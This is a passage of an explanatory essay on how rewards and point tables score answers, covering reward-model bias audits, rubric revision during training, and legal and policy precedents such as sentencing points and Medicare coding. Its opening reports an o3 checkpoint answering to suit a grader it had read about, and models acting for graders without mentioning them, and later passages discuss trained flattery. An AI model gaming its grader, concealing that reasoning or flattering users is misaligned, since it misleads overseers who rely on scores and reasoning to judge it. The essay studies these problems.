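Some of this behaviour is visible without special training. When asked for a random odd number, a late o3 checkpoint noticed stray data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to measure the problem, because a model can act to suit a grader without mentioning it. On tests aimed at reward-seeking, two of the checkpoints mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to suit them in 39–42%.

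Meinke, a co-author of the study, believes that current models are fairly consistently reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result by applying the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training on program-checked tasks. The effect didn't appear. This was a single small project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

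One possible explanation is the variety of the training. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose two strategies each start in 1% of a policy's answers. One is a trick that works in a single environment and becomes 10% more common, relative to ordinary answers, with each training step there. The other, reasoning about the grader, gains only 2% per step but works in every environment. After 500 steps in a single environment, nearly all answers use the trick. If the 500 steps are instead spread evenly across 50 environments, each with its own trick, each trick gets only 10 steps and becomes about 2.6 times as common relative to ordinary answers, while reasoning about the grader ends up in more than 99% of answers.

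*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Debate about such changes has been mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to let researchers compare and test the arguments quantitatively.

If more varied training favours reward-seeking, as the toy model suggests, task-specific rubrics may encourage it more than a single learned reward model. Each prompt has its own hidden list of criteria, so guessing what the grader will look for raises the score on every prompt, whereas a policy trained on a reward model that generally scores long answers higher can simply learn to write long answers. None of these studies tests that difference. A developer could test it by training two copies of a policy, one on each kind of score,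 and measuring their grader gaps.

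## Reading, testing and contesting the score

Someone auditing a score may want to know which features of an answer earn reward, how a policy will behave after training on that reward, or whether one result is correct. A point table shows what earns reward. The ear-pain table, for example, gives 4 points for naming warning signs and none for brevity. Researchers can also test a table's lines separately, as the Sentencing Commission did in 2022 when it checked whether the extra points for offending while under sentence helped to predict reoffending.

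The table is less useful for predicting the effects of training, because those also depend on the grader and the policy. In one case, training with medical rubrics made a model's answers worse. Anyone could have read the rubrics, but the fault was much easier to see after researchers edited some answers and watched the reward change. To contest a single result, a person needs the grader's verdict on each item, the facts behind each verdict, and someone with the power to correct the result.

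A learned reward model has no list of points to read, so auditors have to infer what it rewards by experimenting on it or by examining the comparisons it was trained on.

### Scoring every possible word

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model handles as a unit. There were about 128,000 answers for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

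One small Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love", "wonder" and "hope". Its lowest-scoring answers included "murderers" and "Hitler", but also "pathologist" and "blacks". The researchers compared such rankings with 1.8 million choices from a website where visitors pick which of two things they rank higher. Out of about 7,500 entries, the visitors put "Black people" around 200th, while the reward models put it around 6,600th on average. One possible reason is that harmful text often mentions such groups, so a model trained to mark down harmful text also marks down mentions of them. The visitors were not a representative sample, though, and they saw pictures that the models did not.

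The search also showed that half of the models scored common words higher than rare ones on the "greatest thing" question, a preference nobody would write into a point table. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how positive each word was.

The follow-up study *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons. The one built on Gemma ranked "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama ranked "Freedom" highest. The underlying language models already differed in this way before any preference training. When the researchers trained their own reward models on both, with identical data and settings, the difference was surprisingly durable. An auditor would not have found it by reading every comparison in the training data, because both models were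 trained on the same ones.

Scoring every possible answer is feasible only when answers are very short. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 16 billion two-token answers, and a reply to the worried parent is hundreds of tokens long. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. It needs access to the model's parameters, and many of the high-scoring strings it found were ungrammatical or full of emojis. A policy that writes fluently from the start might never produce such strings.

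### Changing one feature at a time

Comparing the average scores of long and short answers can't show whether a reward model favours length or the information that tends to come with it. *RATE* (2024) treats the problem as one of cause and effect. A language model rewrites each answer to change a single feature, and the auditor calculates

effect of the feature = average of [r(answer with it) − r(same answer without it)]

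In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model look at sampled answers with their scores and propose features that seemed to raise the reward. Other models rewrote answers to add or remove each feature. The researchers kept a feature if it raised the reward but an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred answers without it. They then asked for variations on the best candidates and repeated the process.

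They tried this on a Skywork reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test. Of 17 suspected biases, 10 held up on new prompts. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics, which the search found through a typing error in one sampled answer. The most worrying appeared in answers to questions about events that never happened. Adding specific invented details to these answers raised the score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 predicts that people would choose that version 93% of the time.

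Preferences also changed with the topic. Formatting an answer as a list raised its score by 2.30 when the user wanted a how-to guide, and by 0.02 on a broad mix of prompts. An auditor who used only the broad mix would have concluded that lists don't matter.

The method depends on its judge. One confirmed "bias" was towards suggesting that someone who believes a conspiracy theory see a mental health professional if the topic is distressing, which some people would call good advice. The method also depends on the sampled answers. When the researchers planted biases, the search was best at proposing features that some sampled answers had and others lacked. It is therefore unlikely to find a trick that the policy hasn't started using yet.

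He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a model to explain why one answer scored higher than another, and tested each explanation in both directions. Adding the named feature to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that one. These are the shares of explanations that passed both tests, across three reward models:

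| Source of the explanation | Passed both tests |
|---|---|
| An earlier method with a fixed list of features | 19–23% |
| GPT-4o, without special training | 35–38% |
| *RewardExplainer*, after training on test results | 38–48% |

Even the best version failed at least one test more than half the time. Some failures may come from clumsy rewriting, but an explanation that merely sounds right is weak evidence about a reward model. Testing for known biases is still worthwhile. *One Bias After Another* (2026) checked five reward models, most of them near the top of the rankings, and found biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence.

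### Recovering principles from choices

Auditors can also study the comparisons. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) reverses Anthropic's method of training a model from written principles. A language model takes pairs of answers with the annotators' choices and generates principles that would explain the choices. The algorithm merges similar principles, tests how well each one predicts the choices, and keeps the best as a short "constitution".

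The result looks like a point table, but its principles have no point values. Suppose the recovered principles are "prefer answers that name warning signs", "prefer thorough answers" and "prefer plain language". Reply B names the warning signs, while reply A is more thorough and uses plainer language. If each principle gets one vote, A wins, but a judge who thinks warning signs matter most would choose B.

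Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how often this matters. They applied the same principles in two ways, by majority vote and by asking an AI judge to read the whole list. The two methods agreed on only 73% of comparisons. The judge reproduced 64.5% of the annotators' choices and the vote 60.7%, where guessing would get 50%. Rewriting vague principles brought both methods to about 65%, which still left about a third of the choices unexplained. Different AI models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both marked a principle as applicable, they agreed 73% of the time on which answer it favoured.

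Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) took a more statistical approach in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trained a small network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the difference between two answers using about four features out of 32. They used a language model to put each feature into words and a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

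Across seven datasets, these features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. They also showed that in data from LMArena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, even though many of the refused requests were harmful. The researchers reversed the choices in the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gets 25%), with no loss on other subjects.

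These figures describe correlations. In one dataset, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, though three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Most of the mentions were irrelevant to the question, but a reward model could still learn to penalise the subject and mark down answers to questions that are about sustainability. The method also cannot find a preference that the data never tested. If both answers in every pair name the warning signs, nobody can tell from the choices whether annotators value them.

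Datasets also differ in what they reward. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that two of three datasets favoured polite answers, while the third, from public chatbot voting, showed no preference either way.

Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that asking annotators what they value reveals little about the concrete features that their ratings reward. Ratings were at least as closely linked to length, formatting and the wording of refusals, which the survey didn't cover, as to the qualities it did cover. Similarly, a committee that writes down what it values may produce a point table that its own members wouldn't follow when choosing between two answers. That doesn't necessarily make the table wrong, since people might prefer their considered priorities to their taste in formatting.

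### Predicting what training will produce

Suppose an audit finds that a feature adds 2 points to a reward model's score. Whether training will make the feature common depends on how often the policy already uses it. An idealised form of training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(s·r), where r is the score and s is the strength of training. At s = 5, answers with the feature become about 22,000 times more likely relative to the rest. With the same reward model, a feature that starts in 1% of answers ends up in 99.6% of them, while one that starts in one answer in a billion ends up in about 0.002%.

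In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this point for developers who try to remove a bias. They constructed four cases with the same reward, correction and test data but different starting policies. Every score an auditor could compute on the test data was identical across the cases, even if the auditor knew the true quality of each answer. Yet after training, the correction succeeded cleanly in the first case, succeeded but encouraged another bias in the second, merely replaced one bias with another in the third, and overcorrected in the fourth. Their framework covers any numerical reward, including one from a rubric, so a readable point table doesn't avoid the problem.

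They also showed the effect in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token, in three strengths and with four runs of each:

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

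The penalty shortened the answers, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. An auditor who checked only those two results would have approved the change. But the penalty probably also reduced hedging, because hedging takes words and reward models tend to favour answers that sound confident anyway.

Averages across prompts can also hide a length bias within prompts, which is the bias that matters because training compares answers to the same prompt. One published correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length over a whole test set from 0.32 to 0.04. But within each prompt, four strong reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their length preference before the correction, whichever direction that had been.

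Lamparth and colleagues recommend that auditors run the corrected reward against at least two starting policies, either in short training runs or by selecting the best of several answers, and then measure correctness, length, confidence and flattery together. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence of this kind. Even a full set of these measurements does not show how a correction affects features that nobody measured.

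### What courts have required

Courts have mostly heard challenges to single results, because the people before them have lost a benefit, a job or their liberty. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the US Supreme Court approved the Social Security Administration's published disability grid. The grid combines a person's remaining capacity for work with their age, education and work experience, and each line directs a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled". Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a back condition, was found "not disabled" under the grid. The Supreme Court overturned a lower court's ruling that the agency must name particular jobs she could do.

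The Supreme Court disagreed. The agency could settle once, by a general rule, whether enough suitable jobs exist in the national economy, because the answer doesn't depend on the individual claimant. Campbell could still present evidence about her own abilities at a hearing or argue that the grid didn't fit her case. Because the grid was published, claimants could also see which facts were worth disputing. At the time, for example, a neighbouring line for people who could not communicate in English led to the opposite result.

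The Wisconsin judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had seen a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool, that rated him a high risk for reoffending. Loomis could check the answers that went into the score, but the tool's developer treated the weights as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. It also required written warnings, including that the weights were secret, that the score described groups rather than individuals, and that some studies had raised concerns about how the tool treated minority offenders. These warnings may make a judge more cautious, but they don't help a defendant find an error in the calculation.

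A federal court in Texas took a stricter view in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district used a private company's statistical model to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and low scores could cost teachers their jobs. Neither the teachers nor the district could reproduce the scores. Correcting one teacher's score could also change others, because the model calculated them together. The court found that a jury could conclude that the district had violated the teachers' right to a fair procedure, since they had no meaningful way to check their scores for mistakes. It held that the remedy for an unfair secret score would be to stop using it, not to make the company reveal its trade secrets. The teachers lost a separate claim that the scores were too irrational to use at all. The district settled before trial.

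In the most recent of the four cases, an Austrian operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company, assessed her automatically. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that she was entitled to an explanation. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the explanation must allow the person to understand the decision and challenge it.

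The company had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, and a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that a company could instead tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

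In principle, a learned score could meet the standard the court suggested. The experiment that reveals a bias can also show that a reply scored 0.7 and would have scored 1.6 if it had named the warning signs. But *RewardExplainer*'s failure rate suggests that a company should run that experiment for the actual case and not rely on a fluent explanation. Meeting the standard is much easier with a point table, because the list of points shows how the score would change.

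These rulings apply only loosely to training rewards. A reward in training scores answers, not people, so users who received flattering answers from GPT-4o in April 2025 had no individual score to challenge. They could only complain about the model's overall behaviour.

### Does publishing the weights invite gaming?

Medicare Advantage is a large test of a point table that everyone can read. In this American programme, private insurers cover people entitled to Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people. The government pays insurers more for sicker members, based on published weights for age, sex and recorded diagnoses. If the base payment is $1,000 a month, recording a diagnosis with a weight of 0.3 brings the insurer another $3,600 a year, whether or not the member's treatment changes.

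The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated in March 2025 that insurers' more intensive coding of diagnoses would make that year's risk scores about 10% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare, even after a standard 5.9% reduction meant to correct for the problem. The difference was worth about $40 billion. The health department's inspector general examined diagnoses that appeared only in insurers' health risk assessments and related reviews of medical charts, with no other sign of care in the same year, and estimated that they produced $7.5 billion in payments for 2023.

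Some of the extra coding reflects more complete records, because doctors in traditional Medicare have less reason to record every condition. Keeping the weights secret probably would not have prevented the rest. Insurers know which diagnoses they submitted and how much they received for each of their millions of members, so their analysts could estimate the weights quite accurately.

A designer can instead publish the weights and make them smaller than the data seem to justify. Frankel and Kartik (2022) analyse this in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. In a simplified version of their model, a designer wants to estimate each person's true quality q but sees only a measure x, which people can inflate:

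x = q + w·g

Here w is the weight the designer puts on the measure and g is the person's ability to game it. The estimate is w·x plus a constant. If q and g are unrelated and both have a variance of 1, the average squared error is

(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term is the loss from ignoring part of the real information. The second is the loss from gaming, which grows quickly as the weight rises because a higher weight both encourages gaming and passes more of it into the estimate.

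| Weight w | Error from underusing the measure | Error from gaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

If nobody gamed the measure, a weight of 1 would be perfect. A designer who keeps refitting the weight to the latest data will settle at 0.68. The best weight is 0.59, but it is hard to stick to because, once people have adapted to it, a weight of 0.74 would fit the current data better. Adopting that weight would bring the gaming back.

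Medicare did something similar in a payment formula that it phased in between 2024 and 2026. The formula gives the same weight to diabetes with and without complications, so recording the more serious form no longer raises the payment for diabetes itself. But insurers are paid too little for members who really have complications.

In the idealised form of training a policy, halving every weight halves all the rewards, which is the same as halving the strength of the optimisation. This limits the damage from a flawed score, but stopping training earlier would do the same.

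### Secrecy and repeated attempts

Keeping people uncertain about the weights can help under some conditions. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies a worker with two tasks who knows which is easier when the employer does not. Suppose the worker has ten hours, and an hour produces 1 unit of the easier task or 0.8 units of the harder one. If every unit earns $1, the worker spends all ten hours on the easier task, even though the employer needs both.

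Now the employer announces that a coin toss at the end will decide which task counts. A worker who dislikes risk will hedge by working on both. If logarithmic utility, a standard formula for risk aversion, describes the worker's preferences, the best plan is to spend five hours on each task, producing 5 units of one and 4 of the other. To leave the worker as well off as before, the employer has to raise the rate to about $2.24 a unit. Average pay is then $10.06 instead of $10, and the extra six cents compensate the worker for the risk.

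The trick fails on a worker who cares only about average pay. An hour on the easier task still earns more on average, so that worker ignores the harder one. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so a policy has the same incentive. For example, *Rubric Dropout* randomly removes items at each step, but if all items have equal weight, this doesn't change any answer's average score. Any benefit must then come from how training proceeds, perhaps because noisier rewards slow the spread of an exploit.

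Keeping a fixed table secret offers even weaker protection. Someone who can submit replies and see exact scores can learn all ten weights in the ear-pain table with only eleven replies, one that meets no items and ten that each meet a different item. A policy in training can learn to raise its score without working out the weights.

A rough calculation shows how fast training can find a flaw. Suppose some phrase wrongly earns an extra 0.05, and scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half of the policy's answers contain the phrase, the difference reaches three times its standard error after about 576 answers. The small run in *Autorubric* produced 256 answers per step, so it would reach that number in fewer than three steps. If only 1% of answers contain the phrase, it would take about 56 steps. If the policy never writes the phrase, training won't find the flaw. Rarer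 exploiting behaviour therefore makes a flaw harder for training to find, whether or not the table is public.

In the CHERRL runs, policies found most of the planted bonuses from the scores alone. Secrecy can still slow a policy down, as with the medical model that met far more of its rubric's items when it could read them. A policy that reasons about its grader could also use a published rubric, so there is good reason to keep current rubrics out of its training data. Secrecy works best for items that never supply reward. The physicians' criteria that revealed the falling quality of medical answers had no influence on training, so the policy could not learn them. That protection weakens if developers repeatedly choose between models by their scores on the hidden items, since each choice is a form of best-of-n selection.

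During training, the reward model scores the policy's answers hundreds of times per step, but outside auditors can submit answers to it only if the lab gives them access. Wang and colleagues needed only to submit answers and read the scores, which they could do because Skywork had released its model. Christian and colleagues noted in 2025 that no major lab had openly released a reward model, so most of what researchers know about these biases comes from smaller, open ones. A lab could let auditors submit answers under a confidentiality agreement without publishing the model, much as the EU court lets a judge examine a trade secret.

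## Changing the score when it proves wrong

Until November 2023, the federal criminal history score gave defendants extra points, called status points, if they had offended while serving a criminal sentence, including probation or parole. The first Sentencing Commission expected these points to help predict who would offend again. Later commissions checked this against records of who had been rearrested after release.

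The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment #821 Criminal History* (2023) reports that courts applied status points in 38% of cases over five years. The points moved 62% of those people, nearly a quarter of everyone sentenced, into a higher criminal history category. Yet the full score predicted rearrest correctly 65.1% of the time, against 64.9% without status points. Status points added so little probably because the score usually counts the earlier sentence anyway.

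In April 2023 the Commission voted unanimously to abolish status points for people with six or fewer other points. For people with seven or more, it cut them from two points to one. The change affects people who offended while under sentence as follows:

| Other points | Total and category before | Total and category after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7, Category IV | 5, Category III |
| 8 | 10, Category V | 9, Category IV |
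| 9 | 11, Category V | 10, Category V |
| 12 | 14, Category VI | 13, Category VI |

At offence level 20, moving from Category IV to Category III lowers the range from 51–63 months to 41–51. The remaining status point now affects only people with exactly 9 or 12 other points, because it moves them into the next category.

The Commission kept that point partly because it also reflects an offender's "perceived lack of respect for the law". Rearrest data can't show whether such disrespect deserves extra time in prison, so the audit undermined only one of the reasons for the point.

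The same amendment corrected a second fault. People with no criminal history points shared Category I with people who had one point, although 27% of those with no points were rearrested, compared with 42% of those with one. The Commission gave people with no points a two-level reduction if they met further conditions. The finance director did not qualify because of her old theft conviction. Judges had already been sentencing most people with no points outside the recommended range, usually below it. Because the table was advisory, the Commission could also see from their decisions where the table needed correcting.

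### Applying the change to old sentences

Federal law then required the Commission to consider whether people already in prison should benefit. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Meeting Minutes* (2023) record a vote of four to three in favour on August 24. Carlton Reeves, the chair, argued that if the data no longer justified part of a future sentence, they didn't justify it for people still serving one. Another commissioner, John Gleeson, said that the error had harmed people of colour the most. Of those potentially eligible for relief from status points, 43% were Black and 28% Hispanic.

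The three opponents replied that courts need a good reason to reopen a final sentence, and that Congress had told the Commission not to reopen sentences for minor changes. Half of those eligible could expect a reduction of ten months or less. About 50,500 prisoners had received status points but only about 11,500 were likely to qualify, so courts would sort through many hopeless requests. All 24 judges who sent comments opposed reopening the sentences.

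The opponents also had a precedent. In 2010 the Commission had abolished "recency points", extra points for offending again within two years, because they too did little to improve prediction, but it had unanimously refused to apply that change to old sentences. Supporters answered that courts had since coped with tens of thousands of requests after a 2014 cut in drug penalties.

When deciding whether to apply an amendment retroactively, the Commission officially weighs the amendment's purpose, the size of the change and the difficulty of applying it to old cases. *Considering Again When the U.S. Sentencing Commission Should Apply Guideline Amendments Retroactively* (Sentencing Matters Substack, 2026) points out that these factors can support either decision. For example, supporters can say that a small change will cause little disruption, while opponents can say that it isn't worth the trouble.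 The Commission has never explained how it weighs one factor against another.

Even after the vote, a judge has to approve each reduction in a sentence. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Part A of the 2023 Criminal History Amendment Retroactivity Data Report* (2026), courts had decided 17,218 requests about status points by March 31, 2026, and granted 5,901 of them. The granted requests cut the average sentence from 116 months to 104. Nearly half of the reasons courts gave for refusing were that the person had never received status points or that their category would stay the same.

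Courts granted about half as many reductions as the Commission had estimated. Two thirds of the requests failed, much as opponents had warned, although the courts were able to process them. Among districts that decided more than 100 requests, eastern Wisconsin had the lowest success rate (4 of 121) and Maryland the highest (115 of 143), but the two districts may have received different kinds of request.

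The new reduction for people with no points was harder to apply to old cases because it depends on facts that courts had not always needed. For example, it excludes defendants who personally caused substantial financial hardship, and older reports on fraud cases often don't record whether the defendant did. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Part B of the 2023 Criminal History Amendment Retroactivity Data Report* (2025) counts 3,995 reductions from 12,903 requests through September 2025.

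### Tables that go out of date

Some lines of a table stay in force long after they stop being useful. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Amendment Simplification* (2026), the Commission deleted 26 of 298 offence characteristics in 2026, after courts had applied those 26 rarely, if at all, over 25 years. Unused lines do little harm to the results, but they lengthen the manual for everyone who has to consult it.

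A line in a point table can also become harsher without any change to its wording. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Amendment Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) describes the first adjustment of the money tables for inflation since 2015. By 2026, rising prices could push a fraud worth about $70,000 in 2015 prices over the $95,000 threshold, even though no commissioner had voted to punish that fraud more severely.

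Even simple corrections take most of a year. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice* (2026) lists proposals in December 2025 and February 2026, and hearings in February and March. The Commission voted in April and sent the amendments to Congress on April 30, with an effective date of November 1. The Commission's usual timetable gives Congress 180 days to object.

The Commission chose not to consider applying any of the 2026 amendments to old sentences. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice of Proposed 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026) says that three commissioners might have supported doing so for the inflation adjustment, but the law requires four votes. Someone who committed the same fraud as the finance director and was sentenced under the old thresholds therefore can't use the adjustment to have the sentence reduced.

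### Canada's job-offer points

Canada changed a point table more quickly after people began to game it. Its Express Entry system ranks would-be immigrants by points for factors such as age and work experience, then invites high-scoring candidates to apply for permanent residence. *Canada removes bonus CRS points for arranged employment from Express Entry* (Shank and Rodrigues, 2025) reports that a valid job offer used to add 50 or 200 points.

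Many of these offers relied on a labour market impact assessment, in which officials check that the employer is genuine and consider how hiring a foreign worker would affect the labour market. Because these assessments could help someone win permanent residence, people illegally bought and sold them. The Government of Canada's *Canada takes action to reduce fraud in Express Entry system* (2024) announced that job offers would stop earning points, to remove the incentive for this trade. The change took effect three months later, on March 25, 2025, and applied to everyone in the pool but not to people who had already received an invitation.

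The amendment treated genuine and fake offers alike. CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers, objected that it hurt senior managers and specialists most, since candidates over 30 already lose points for age. The amendment's effect on fraud is unclear. IRCC's *CIMM* (2025), the immigration department's briefing for a parliamentary committee that October, repeated that the measure would reduce fraud but gave no figures.

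The government had called the removal temporary, and job-offer points returned in a different form on November 3, 2026. According to IRCC's *2026 Changes to points for Canadian work experience and job offers* (2026), an offer is now worth 100 points, and only in listed high-wage occupations. An occupation qualifies if its median wage is at least 1.3 times that of the whole workforce, so an employer can't earn points for a candidate by promising a higher salary, but could still misdescribe the job. Candidates receive points for the offer or their Canadian work experience, whichever is higher. Experience can earn up to 150 points, so a fake offer would add nothing to some candidates' scores.

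The new rules no longer require the assessment that people had been trading. IRCC's *Canada refocusing Express Entry on top talent that drives economic growth* (2026) says officials will still check whether offers are genuine. By December 1, Anderson's *Job offers earn CRS points again and no LMIA is needed* (2026) was explaining the new rules to employers in Ontario. It is too early to tell whether fraud will return with the points.

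The government consulted widely before this change. IRCC's *2026 consultations on Express Entry reforms* (2026) reports about 17,500 survey responses, 72% of them from people hoping to immigrate through the system. Changing the scores themselves took little work. The department expected to recalculate every existing profile within two weeks, and it paused invitations during that time.

### Correcting a learned reward model

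Under the paediatricians' amendment, for example, a reply that omits the warning signs should never outscore one that names them. To ensure this, they can raise the value of "Names warning signs" from 4 points to 17, one more than the other nine items in the ear-pain table combined. Reply A, which lacks the warning signs, falls from 0.80 to 0.48, and reply B, which has them, rises from 0.80 to 0.88. The edit can change the order of two replies only if one names the warning signs and the other doesn't. As a side effect, each point on the other items falls from 1/20 of the maximum score to 1/33.

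A developer can't make the same edit to a learned reward model, because it has no separate number for warning signs. Developers usually correct a fault by finding or collecting comparisons that involve it, labeling them as the model should have judged them, and retraining the model.

The amount of work depends on how much old data points the other way. Suppose 10,000 comparisons pair an honest answer with a flattering version of it, and annotators chose the flattering version in 5,500 of them. The reward model will then score flattery about 0.2 higher. The developer wants the honest version to score 1.0 higher instead, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means that it has to win about 73% of these comparisons. There are several ways to get there:

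| Change to the data | Comparisons involved |
|---|---|
| Reverse some of the choices that favoured flattery | About 2,800 |
| Delete some of the choices that favoured flattery | About 3,800 |
| Add new comparisons that the honest version always wins | About 10,500 |

If a specialist spends three minutes on each new comparison and earns $100 an hour, the last option costs about $52,500. Reversing the annotators' old choices is much cheaper, but the data no longer record what they preferred. The developer has in effect added an item by hand, but not to a written list where others could find it.

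After retraining, the developer has to check that the targeted pairs have changed order and that other pairs haven't. Training on any comparison can change the scores of unrelated answers, because the model uses the same parameters to score all of them.

The evidence is mixed on whether such corrections last. Movva and colleagues made their reward model more accurate on safety questions by reversing some choices, but they did not test a policy trained on it. Lamparth and colleagues did train policies, and their length penalty lowered accuracy on factual questions. The preferences that Christian, Thompson and colleagues traced to the underlying language model can also persist despite a lot of new comparison data.

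Developers therefore have good reason to keep part of the score in writing. OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards combine written items with fitted weights, and OpenAI presents easy updating as an advantage of the method.

### Rubrics revised during training

Several research groups now change rubrics while a policy is still training. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) wanted to stop graders from crediting answers for things they don't contain. In one case, a patient asked how often to have checkups after a stent operation, and the rubric required the answer to ask where the patient lived. The answer only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader counted the requirement as met.

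To see how common this was, the researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for an item and deleted the content the item required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%.

*MetaRubric* divides training into stages and revises the rubric at the end of each one. It first sorts the items into groups and adjusts their weights:

new weight = base weight × e^τ

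After each stage, each group's τ changes by η × (the group's failure rate − the average failure rate), where η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose η is 0.5 and the policy fails one group of items 60% of the time, compared with an average of 40%. The first update adds 0.1 to τ, which multiplies that group's weights by e^0.1, or about 1.11. Limits on τ keep an optional item that the policy often misses from outweighing a comparable essential one.

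Next, an AI model rewrites unclear items, for example by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The method accepts a revision only if it improves agreement with a reference panel on a separate set of answers. A further review must confirm that the requirement has not changed. Without that review, the revisions could gradually lower the standard to whatever the policy already does.

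By the end of training, the method had revised 45.2% of 10,448 items in rubrics for medical conversations and 60.6% of 8,672 items in rubrics for dental X-rays. These are the results for models with 4 billion parameters:

| Training | HealthBench-Hard, accuracy | Dental X-ray test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| Ordinary training with a fixed grader | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| *MetaRubric* without revisions to items or weights | 9.85 | 21.95 |
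| Full *MetaRubric* | 13.02 | 26.35 |
| New run using only the final rubric | 9.04 | 21.78 |

The rest of the method did no better than ordinary training when the rubric stayed fixed, so the revisions seem to account for the improvement. But another training algorithm scored 13.28 on the medical test without revisions, so they weren't the only way to improve. Fan and Yoon ran each version only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

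In the last row, a new policy trained on the finished rubric gained only 5.0% as much as the original policy on the medical test and 20.7% as much on the X-ray test. Fan and Yoon suggest that each revision suited the mistakes the policy was making at that stage, so the final version was poorly suited to starting training. When Ibarz and colleagues reused finished reward models to train new Atari agents, the agents also did badly in three games.

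An auditor who reads only the final rubric, or tests only the final reward model, may miss much of what shaped the policy. To reconstruct the training, the auditor would need every earlier version and a record of when the developer used each one.

### Policies trained on the old score

Correcting the score does not change the answers of a policy already in use, because the policy no longer receives rewards. The developer then has to train the policy again, whether the correction took one edit to a point table or 10,000 new comparisons for a reward model.

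Further training may not remove the old behaviour either. In the earlier example of idealised training, a 0.2 bonus for flattery raised the share of flattering answers from 50% to 88% at a strength of 10. Suppose the developer then corrects the reward and trains again at the same strength:

| Next step | Flattering answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 88% |
| Continue from the current policy, with no bonus for flattery | 88% |
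| Continue from the current policy, with flattery scoring 0.2 lower | 50% |
| Start again from the original policy, with no bonus for flattery | 50% |

Removing the bonus for flattery does not train the policy to stop flattering. The developer can penalise flattery for a while, but must know how large the old bonus was to avoid correcting too much or too little. A penalty for moving away from the original policy would also reduce flattery. Starting again avoids the problem but discards everything else the policy has learned, much as OpenAI lost any improvements in its GPT-4o update when it withdrew the updated version.

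Training on the old score may also have made good answers so rare that the new score has almost nothing to reward. If only one reply in 10,000 includes the warning signs and each training step samples 256 replies, such a reply will appear about once every 39 steps.

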